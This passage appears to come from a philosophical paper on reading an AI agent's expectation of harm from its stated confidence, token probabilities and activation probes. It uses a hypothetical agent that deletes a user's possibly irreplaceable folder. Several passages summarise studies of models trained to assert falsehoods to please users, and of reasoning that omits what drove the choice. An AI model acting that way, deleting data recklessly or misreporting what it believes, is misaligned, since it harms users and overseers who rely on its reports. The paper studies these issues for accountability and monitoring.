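Imitation may also set the scale a model uses in its reports. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked fourteen models about tip-of-the-tongue states, in which someone knows a word but can't produce it. Individual models reported between 4 and 1,468 such states, while a behavioural count varied at most fourfold. The tendency to report many or few persisted across models of different sizes from the same developer, which suggests that it comes from training. Two agents that report a 1% and a 10% chance of harm for the same folder might likewise differ only in their reporting habits.

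### Readiness to stand by an answer

A rating can depend on an internal state that is not an estimate of truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models on four sets of questions. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to withdraw it and say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the first rating predicted each outcome:

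gap = AUROC for committing or withdrawing − AUROC for being right or wrong.

If stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it should predict whether a model withdraws an answer mainly because wrong answers are the ones worth withdrawing. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the choice to withdraw better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

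Such a gap could arise even if the rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withdraws any answer it rates below some cut-off, the rating will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, because the model bases the choice on the rating. To test this explanation, Kumaran took the models that don't write out reasoning and removed from their ratings whatever token probabilities could predict. If the ratings contained only evidence of correctness plus noise, the remainder should have predicted nothing. Instead it predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49, about chance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of a choice, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66.

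Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a readout of "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer. A disposition like this is not a credence, because it also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that showing a right answer gains g and showing a wrong one loses l, and the model's credence that it is right is p. By the same kind of calculation as for the folder, it should commit only if

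p > l / (g + l).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a model should commit to an answer when its credence in it is above 50%. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, the cut-off rises to 99%. A model with a credence of 90% should therefore commit in the first case and withdraw in the second, so its readiness to commit can change while its credence stays the same.

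However, the experiments don't show that the ratings leave out credence. They compare the ratings with what is true, whereas a credence concerns what the model takes to be true. A model with firm but mistaken opinions would commit to them, so its sincere credences would predict its choices better than they predicted the facts. Removing the part of the ratings that token probabilities can predict wouldn't remove the influence of these opinions if token probabilities don't reflect them. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. A sharper test would tell the model about a heavy penalty for errors before asking for the rating. The rating should stay the same if it reports a credence and fall if it reports a readiness to commit.

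Readiness has some importance for blame in its own right. It is present soon after the answer and seems to influence what the model does next, since steering along a pattern specific to stated confidence changed how often Gemma 4 withdrew. On quality-of-will views, an agent's readiness to act on "nothing will be lost" may also show how little it minds being wrong. But this is a problem for reading the stated number as a credence. If readiness affects the number, an agent that cares little about other people's files may state a lower risk because it is readier to vouch for their safety, and its carelessness would then make it look less reckless.

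### The argument from random sampling

Keeling and Street argue that no single report can directly reveal a model's credence, because the model would have to report a number if and only if that number was its credence. A program draws the report at random, so the model could have reported a different number, and whether the report matches its credence is a matter of chance.

Suppose the disk-space agent has a 60% chance of replying "5%", a 20% chance of "0.5%", a 15% chance of "10%" and a 5% chance of "50%". In one run in five, its stated risk would fall below the 1% threshold, but whether an agent was reckless shouldn't depend on chance. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the underlying problem. If a user sets the program to choose the most likely token every time, the agent will always say "5%", but this doesn't show that 5% is what the agent expects.

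Human reports vary too. Keeling and Street accept that a person with a certain credence may be disposed to name figures close to it, although any one figure is unreliable. They suggest treating models the same way, so that if nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, the model's credence is plausibly around 95%. Repeating the question reduces random error but doesn't remove bias, since a model that had learned to say "5%" about every risk would say it a hundred times. It also doesn't settle whether to use the most common reply or the average, which in the invented case are 5% and 7.1%.

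The comparison with people works only if the replies cluster because of a credence. Keeling and Street objected in 2024 that nobody had described a mechanism that would make models' credences show up in their replies. The stored evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found is part of such a mechanism, at least for confidence in short answers. Given this finding, the sampling argument is a reason to ask a model more than once, but no longer a reason to ignore its reports.

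Randomness can also affect what a model writes before it gives a rating. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, describe earlier findings that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, on another run, a different answer with 95%. Both ratings can't belong to a single consistent set of credences. But each rating concerns the answer already in the context, and the contexts differ once the runs produce different words. The runs are better described as two instances that reached different views because of what each had written. An agent that happens to write "this looks like a cache" may rate the danger lower than one that doesn't.

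### Introspection

A person usually knows whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that it matters for language models because, without it, a model's report about itself might rest on evidence anyone could use. For example, models can sometimes identify their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their text is. This doesn't require introspection, because the clues are in the text and an outside reader can use them just as well.

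Researchers compare how well a model knows itself with how well another model knows it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same records. By contrast, Song and colleagues found in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. They add that one model may predict itself better than another does simply because the two were trained differently.

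On the narrower question of whether its own answers are correct, a model seems to have little advantage over other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted which answers Llama3-70B would get right better than Llama did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) note that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide private knowledge, so they tested questions on which two models differed. Probes on a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than probes on another model's, but only for factual questions and not for mathematics. Because this advantage was measured with probes, it shows that a model contains the information but doesn't establish that the model can report it.

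A more direct method is to change a model's activations and check whether the model reports the change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three models a fixed text with ten marked positions. In some runs they added a pattern for a concept at one position, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With random patterns of the same size, they scored below chance. The researchers also found one small group of attention components that affects whether a model reports a change and another that helps to pick the position. However, they used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and one model reported a change in more than a third of the runs without one. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026),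 Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, both in the 94 scorable trials with an intervention and in the 96 without one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even success would show introspection in a strong sense, because a model might notice that something is odd without representing its own state as altered. They added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept without tampering with its activations, and four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused change still counts as introspection, provided the report depends on that change.

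This dispute matters less for foresight than it might seem, because an agent can judge a risk without introspection. Someone asked "Do you think it will rain?" normally looks at the sky rather than examining their own thoughts. An agent can likewise reach a sincere judgement about the risk to a folder by considering the folder. Introspection matters when an investigator asks what the agent thought earlier, because considering the folder again may produce a new judgement.

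Asking a model about an internal state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as interest and wellbeing from 0 to 9 during conversations, and used probes to track the same states before and after each question. The question shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and probes agreed, the reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, while the reading before it explained only 2%. Expectations of harm may behave differently from emotional states, but the result is a reason not to treat an answer given after the deletion as a record of what the agent expected beforehand.

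### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain more information than the confidence they finally state. Podolak and Verma gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote. With no reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.85. On factual questions, its confidence became more informative but its answers did not become more accurate. A second model that read only the reasoning predicted the first model's errors almost as well (AUROC 0.84).

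Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no hidden confidence to read out and has to explore possible answers in writing first. This is in tension with the stored evaluation in Gemma, whose ratings reached an AUROC of 0.71 without any reasoning. The models and questions differ, so both findings could hold. The second reader's success shows that the reasoning contains enough information to reconstruct the rating, but the first model could also have used another source.

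A model's written reasoning can also lag behind the answer it has settled on. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models and could often read the final answer from the activations well before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions. The text changed course almost only in responses where the internal readings also shifted sharply, so these changes seem genuine. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find the early answer in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Just before that model mentioned an option it would later reject, the activations indicated that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%. A reading taken midway may therefore show what the model is about to write rather than what it believes.

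In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models reasoned and answered repeatedly with their earlier attempts in view. The probabilities of their answers rose towards certainty, but their accuracy did not improve. A model's reasoning can also omit what drove its choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models that used hints planted in a prompt mentioned them in only a minority of cases. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

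In the folder case, the main advantage of written reasoning is that it shows what the agent considered. The agent wrote "This may be the only copy, but the user wants space" before acting, and that sentence is about the harm itself. It is closer to Zimmerman's conscious thought than any percentage is. If the reasoning doesn't mention a risk, that is weaker evidence, since an agent may take account of a risk without writing it down.

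### Sincerity and trained reports

A report is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how training on human approval affects sincerity in a shopping assistant. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information, and in 11.8% of cases where it knew the feature was missing. Afterwards the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers measured the model's beliefs by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. An agent trained to please could learn in the same way to call a deletion safe while other measures of its belief still indicated danger.

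Such training can also alter the belief, at least in part. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers, and the model then stated similar falsehoods on new questions. Its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth, but a probe was less able to separate true answers from false ones than before. The researchers then taught models false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. The first used texts from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it. The second used texts from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Both sets of trained models asserted the same falsehoods, but after the second method, the probe rated the false version as truer in most cases.

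Two agents could therefore both say "the folder has a backup" and not be equally to blame. One has come to believe it and has at least a claim to be excused, while the other has only learned to say it. The sentence doesn't distinguish them, and the evidence that they differ comes from readings of their internal states, which also need defending.

Training can also bring reports closer to other readings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that matches a model's wording to its internal uncertainty, and claims that the method leaves the underlying beliefs unchanged. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from a small Gemma model and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were correct. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77,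 but Cacioli does not claim that the model became better at judging itself. Its answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 57% to 50%, and it almost always stated a confidence of either "5%" or "95%". The result was exploratory and came after the planned version of the experiment had failed.

### Stated confidence and the tests for blame

If the question is well chosen, a stated number easily passes the first two tests, because it can be about the destruction of the only copy and it comes in degrees, provided the scale is fine enough near zero. Whether it passes the test of presence depends on when the agent produced it. If the agent wrote "about 5%" before running the command, the number was in its context and available for further reasoning, because the network processed it while choosing what to do.

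An experimenter could test whether the figure guided the choice by changing "5%" to "0.5%" in the agent's notes and seeing whether deletion becomes more likely. Even a clear effect would leave some doubt about whether the agent was sincere, since an agent can act on a number it copied from a manual. Further evidence comes from how well one stated number predicts an agent's choices across many cases.

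An answer given only after the deletion is weaker on every test except the first two. On Levy's view it might still count for something, because a quick, sensible "5%" suggests that the information was easy to retrieve. But the agent may have thought of the risk only because it was asked, just as a word from a passenger would have reminded Nadia of the children. An investigator can reduce this problem by restoring the context as it stood just before the command and asking several fresh runs about the risk. The replies would show what an agent in that position says when asked about the danger, but not that the danger had occurred to the original agent, which nobody asked.

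## Token probabilities and repeated answers

The agent's stated "5%" depends partly on chance, which can be removed by reading the network's probabilities before the program picks a word. When someone asks the disk-space agent whether deleting the folder will destroy the only copy, the network gives "yes" a probability of 20%, and would give it almost the same probability on every run with the same context. It is less clear that the 20% is a degree of belief, since it is the probability of the word "yes" coming next.

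### How scores become probabilities

The network first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. A temperature of 2 halves the scores and lowers the probability to 73%, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles them and raises it to 98%. A higher temperature makes the tokens' probabilities more equal but never changes their order.

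If the disk-space agent's 20% was its probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1, the same token scores would give "yes" a probability of 33% at a temperature of 2, 6% at 0.5 and just under 1% at 0.3. The agent and the folder are the same in each case, but at 0.3 the deletion would count as an acceptable risk.

### From words to a proposition

A credence is about a proposition, such as that the files will be lost, and researchers have several ways to derive one from a model's probabilities over words. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) separates the probability of an answer from the probability that the answer is true. Its example is the question "What is 952 − 55?", which GPT-3 answers with "897". The first probability is that of the model producing "897". To measure the second, researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the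 probability of "True", a measure now known as P(True). P(True) works better for questions with several correct answers, because those answers have to share the first probability between them even though each can be true.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which would be 0.8 here, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts it from 1 to measure a model's uncertainty about a single response. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it still measures how predictable the wording was, so a true statement in unusual words can score worse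 than a false cliché.

Repeated sampling can measure a model's confidence in an answer even when the wording varies. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies, have a second model reduce each one to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. They use the most common answer's share of the replies as the model's confidence in it.

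Counting a model's repeated answers and reading its token probabilities are closely related. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) consider a model that chooses between options, such as two brands of nappies, and may write some text before choosing. They read the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice and rescale them so that the options add up to 1. An option's rescaled probability is the chance that a run will pick it, given the text written so far. The average of this probability over everything a run might write therefore equals how often the model picks that option in the long run. The proof assumes that the program samples tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities. In an experiment with simulated shoppers, reading the probabilities took up to 20 times less computation than counting choices. Sun and Zhang call their measure "model belief"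 but take no position on whether models believe anything.

Answer frequencies average over many runs, which is a problem for blame because blame concerns the particular run that acted. Suppose that half of the disk-space agent's runs begin "this looks like a cache" and then give "yes" a probability of 0.5%, while the other half begin "nobody has backed this up" and give it 39.5%. Over many runs, "yes" turns up 20% of the time, though no run gave it a probability of 20%. If the run that deleted the folder had taken it for a cache, its probability for "yes" was below the 1% threshold.

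### Settings that the user chooses

Keeling and Street object that a credence should belong to the model, while answer frequencies depend on the temperature someone chose. Other sampling settings also change these frequencies. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p close to 0, a model will give the same answer nearly every time, however evenly its probabilities were spread.

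Keeling and Street partly answer their own objection. Training also uses a temperature, usually 1, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities at that temperature predict text well. So 1 is a non-arbitrary choice for sampling too, and by the same reasoning the program should sample from all the tokens. This reply deals with the distortion, but as Keeling and Street point out, it gives no reason to think that the undistorted frequencies track credences. It is also more convincing for a purely pre-trained model than for a working agent, because later training that rewards good answers changes the same probabilities for a purpose other than predicting text, so they need not be best estimates of anything.

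### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues offer the positive account that Keeling and Street found missing. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection, and they build it up from the question "Is it the case that p?" A first attempt equates the model's credence in p with the probability that it continues with "yes". This is too low, because a model can also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p), the probability of assent. That is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address it. So they work out the probability of dissent, ds(p), in the same way and take the ratio:

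cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In practice, it may be enough to use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone, which is known as the Yes-No approximation. If the disk-space agent gives "yes" 18% and "no" 72%, its credence in the loss is 18/(18 + 72), or 20%.

Keeling and Street follow almost the same steps but reject the result. They accept leaving out "triangle" or "Basingstoke", which express no attitude to the question. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express attitudes, and the ratio leaves them out too. It is also unclear how to combine, for example, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

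Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because they think "I am quite sure that p" assents to p and adds a comment on the speaker's own state. If the comment helped determine the credence, nobody could ask whether the model's expressions of certainty matched its credence. This is a fair reason to exclude "I am quite sure", but it works less well for a model that mostly hedges. If "yes" gets 2%, "no" gets 8% and "possibly" gets 85%, the ratio is again 20%, but it now rests on a tenth of the probability and leaves out "possibly", which may be the agent's most informative response to a question about risk.

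Keeling and Street also object that rewording a question changes the probabilities, and negating the question is a severe test of this. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. Some items, for example, asked whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, and rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" much as the Yes-No approximation does. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was the more probable answer to both questions. Evasive replies can't explain this, because "yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of the probability before rescaling. The average error was 0.12 when the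 model stated its probabilities instead, and 0.06 for Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities.

For entailment, the average probabilities were 11% for "the label is entailment" and 42% for "the label is not entailment". A coherent pair, such as 34.5% and 65.5%, would be more accurate whether or not the label is entailment. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If the label is entailment, the original pair scores 0.97 and the coherent pair scores 0.86. If it isn't, they score 0.35 and 0.24. The philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences can always be improved on in this way, and Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model trained to be truthful ought to have coherent ones. They don't make coherence part of what a credence is, so they could say that Qwen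 has credences and is irrational.

This defence is consistent, but it leaves an investigator with two estimates of the risk. If the disk-space agent gave 11% to "the files will be lost" and 42% to "the files will not be lost", it foresaw a risk of 11% by the first question and 58% by the second. On a quality-of-will view, an agent that deletes the files at 11% weighs the loss at less than about 8 times the gain, while one that deletes them at 58% weighs it at less than three-quarters of the gain. Li and colleagues think the incoherence comes partly from the method of reading and not from the model's underlying judgement. If so, the Minimal Assent Connection is doubtful as a definition, because it treats the reading as the judgement, but it could still be a way to gather evidence.

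### Comparisons with stated confidence

Researchers have mostly compared stated confidence with token probabilities on test questions with known answers. Studies from before 2025 used older models and disagreed about which measure was better. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". For Llama 2, the stated verdict matched whether the answer was right in 45% of cases, compared with 73% for a verdict based on token probabilities. But the token probabilities needed a cut-off tuned on similar questions, and the best cut-off varied widely between sets of questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) had reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

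*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito et al., 2024) measured how well models' token probabilities agreed with their stated certainty. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.42 for GPT-4 and was near zero for GPT-3. One mismatch suggests a reason. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a token probability of 0.99 and then rated its certainty at 0.2. "School" is clearly the best option on the list, but GPT-4 has no childhood friend. The token probability may reflect how "School" compares with the other options, while the stated certainty may reflect whether the answer is true of GPT-4.

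Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that whether token probability or stated confidence better separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones can depend on the text that precedes the answer. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. After the bare question, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.57 against 0.70 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability, their AUROC was 0.76. The better measure clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations.

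The same change raised the average token probability of an answer from 15% to 73%, and most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. They advise anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide whether to give an answer to measure it under the prompt that produced the answer. For foresight, the corresponding context is all the input the agent had when it issued the command. A probability measured later, with a simple question about a folder, may differ greatly from the one the agent would have had at the time.

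Fewer results cover agents' actions. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether other agents' calls to outside software were correct. They compared its rating from 0 to 100 with the probability it gave to the verdict "yes". The probability had the higher AUROC on five of six sets of tasks, by 0.09 to 0.18. The same model produced both, so its rating left out information that it had. However, the model was judging correctness, not harm.

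### What later training does to the probabilities

Purely pre-trained models are often well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues explain why. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer to questions of some kind, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of text, and pre-training tends to make such easy improvements. This improvement requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. On this explanation, calibration should be poor when a model reasons at length first, because it can't yet estimate which answer it will reach. The explanation also doesn't guarantee calibration after further training for a goal other than predicting text. In tests on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, the only reliably calibrated models were purely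 pre-trained ones that answered directly.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration of six open models before and after they were tuned to follow instructions. It used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. On multiple-choice questions, the error of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19 on average, and to 0.22 with the usual chat format. When the researchers asked the tuned models about every option in turn, including the wrong ones, the error averaged 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True).

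They also found that a model gave an answer a higher P(True), by 16 percentage points on average, when it appeared as the model's own reply than when a user had supplied it. If this carries over to actions, an agent asked whether a deletion command it wrote was safe will lean towards "yes", and an investigator would do better to present the command as someone else's proposal.

Most working agents have had this kind of training, and many reason before they act, so the best explanation of why token probabilities should match frequencies doesn't apply to them. Poor calibration doesn't settle whether the probabilities are credences, since a credence can be inaccurate. But token probabilities measure how likely the agent is to say something, and as with stated confidence, that may differ from what it believes. If tuning moves "no, nothing will be lost" from 80% to 99.5%, the agent may have become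 more sure that nothing will be lost, or only more inclined to say so.

### When nobody has asked a question

All the readings so far need a question, or at least an answer, but the disk-space agent produced a command. Suppose that command had a token probability of 97%. This is the chance that the agent would issue the command in that context, not its confidence about what would happen next. An agent could be 97% likely to delete because it saw almost no danger, or because it saw a serious danger and gave it no weight. Sun and Zhang's proof likewise links token probabilities to how often a model makes a choice.

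The command's probability is also a poor measure of success. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns that a model may give a high probability to fluent but wrong output, and uses these probabilities only as one input to a separate estimate. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used a second model to score agents' actions by multiplying the token probabilities together. Harder tasks required longer actions, so the estimates were nearly always close to zero. Even a good measure of success could miss the danger. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's confidence that it should use a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be wrong in different directions. Both are separate from its credence that the tool will hurt someone.

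Repeating the task doesn't help much in measuring an agent's credence in harm. Zhao and colleagues found that agents from one widely used family of models produced an identical call in 94% to 96% of repeats. For these agents, agreement between repeats only weakly predicted whether a call was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.6. An agent that deletes a folder on every run has a stable policy, but it could hold any view of the risk.

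Many companies hide their models' token probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues propose using those of a smaller open model that sees the same context and command. On 139 hard coding problems, a second model's verdict separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.60 for the agent's stated confidence, so a second model could be a useful safeguard. But if the second model gives data loss a probability of 60%, that is at best indirect evidence of what the agent expected. It is evidence of what someone could have worked out from the agent's context, which matters on capacity views of blame.

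An investigator with access to the agent's own token probabilities can add the question "Will this destroy the only copy?" to the context as it stood before the command, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These probabilities concern the harm itself and can distinguish 0.5% from 5%, although nobody has shown that such small differences are meaningful. On the Minimal Assent Connection, they give the credence the agent already had, because the definition concerns what the model would say if asked. But the definition applies to any proposition that anyone can put into a question, including countless ones that played no part in the agent's processing. Like Nadia's belief about the children, such a credence need not have been in mind at the time. It fails Zimmerman's test, and it could meet Levy's only with separate evidence that the same information was already guiding the agent.

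The agent's own reasoning offers a better candidate. While writing it, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words without prompting from an investigator. Some of these probabilities bear on the danger, but many do not. Suppose the agent writes "Deleting this folder will" and gives "free" 90% and "destroy" 2%. The 2% is not its credence in a loss, because the words share a fixed total probability even though the deletion could both free space and destroy files. Suppose instead that the agent writes "These files have" and is about to add either "a backup" or "no backup". These alternatives exclude each other. The probability of "no", say 20%, also comes in degrees, concerns something closely related to the harm, and exists shortly before the agent acts.

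Even this number is used only briefly, because the program picks one word and passes it on without its probability. If it picks "a", the rest of the reasoning starts from the statement that the files have a backup, and the 20% appears nowhere in the text. Later processing can still draw on the activations that produced the 20%, which can carry more information than the probability or a stated number. Whether any doubt remained when the agent ran the command therefore depends on those activations.

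## Readings from a model's internal activations

An agent's activations can contain information about a risk that the agent never states. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe. In the disk-space case, the probe's estimate of the risk of data loss was 60%, while the agent said 5% and then deleted the folder as if the risk were under 1%. If the 60% was the agent's own expectation, the agent foresaw a probable loss. But the probe could also have derived that estimate by combining facts that the agent itself never combined.

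### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with labelled examples. For the disk-space agent, these might be several thousand past deletions, with a 1 for each that destroyed an only copy and a 0 for each that didn't. The researchers run the text that preceded each command through the network and record the activations at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers. A fitting program then looks for one weight per activation, and a constant b, that make this formula give high values for harmful deletions and low values for harmless ones:

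P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. If there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.3, with weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.5, z would be 0.4 and the output would be 60%. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples, so researchers test it on deletions it was not fitted to. A harder test uses a different kind of deletion, such as deleting databases instead of folders. Researchers often fit and test a probe at every layer and keep the best one.

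Researchers deliberately limit a linear probe to a weighted sum of the model's activations, because a more complex classifier might solve the problem itself. A linear probe succeeds only if such a sum is enough to separate the two groups.

### What an observer could infer

Even a probe that only computes a weighted sum of activations can combine clues that the agent never combined. Suppose the activations separately record that a folder is called "thesis", that nobody has copied it elsewhere this year and that it sits on a shared disk. A probe trained on past deletions may give a 60% chance that deleting the folder would cause an irreplaceable loss, because such folders were often irreplaceable in its training data. The agent could have registered each fact without drawing any conclusion about a loss.

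Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found probes that had learned something other than what their designers intended. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method of training probes on true and false sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. These probes did well on new subjects but failed on sentences with "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, along with the original, positive versions of the science sentences. The new probes still did poorly on negated science sentences.

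More varied examples might have helped, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt they would solve the problem. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know, and most such sentences are also widely believed and appear in textbooks. A probe that detected "most people would agree with this" would therefore pass the same tests as one that detected what the model believes. A probe for data loss might similarly detect that people would call a deletion risky.

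They also object to treating the probe's output as the model's credence. Training penalises only the probe for poor probabilities, so the probe learns whichever conversion of activations into probabilities scores best on the training examples. Suppose half of the deletions in those examples were harmful, but only 1 in 100 of those the agent encounters is. An output of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and correcting for the rarer harm divides those odds by 99, which gives a probability of 1.5%. If 1 in 200 were harmful, the corrected figure would be 0.75%, below the threshold for the folder. The correction changes only the constant b, and the agent and its activations are the same in each case.

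Some probes need no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues train theirs on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives these p₁ and p₂, its penalty is

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as coherent credences would. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything, but it also favours extreme answers. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, however strongly the model itself believes either sentence. At best, such a probe could reveal which of the two sentences a model believes. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

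Later experiments weaken these objections but do not remove them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe that mostly distinguished models that had absorbed a false story from models that had only learned to assert it. Its readings therefore did not just reflect the facts or what a model would say. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the model's own answers or choices, so that the labels do not depend on what the researchers know about the facts. However, such a probe may detect a plan or a habit rather than a belief.

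### Better calibrated forecasts

A probe can give more accurate probabilities than the model states. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model receives a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and usually some news articles. It reasons in writing, then states an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the answer would be right. The probe also used how activations vary together over the course of the text, which made it somewhat more complex than the one described above.

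On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was overconfident when it stated high probabilities. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on news from two sources outside the training data, although its error on one of them rose to 0.140.

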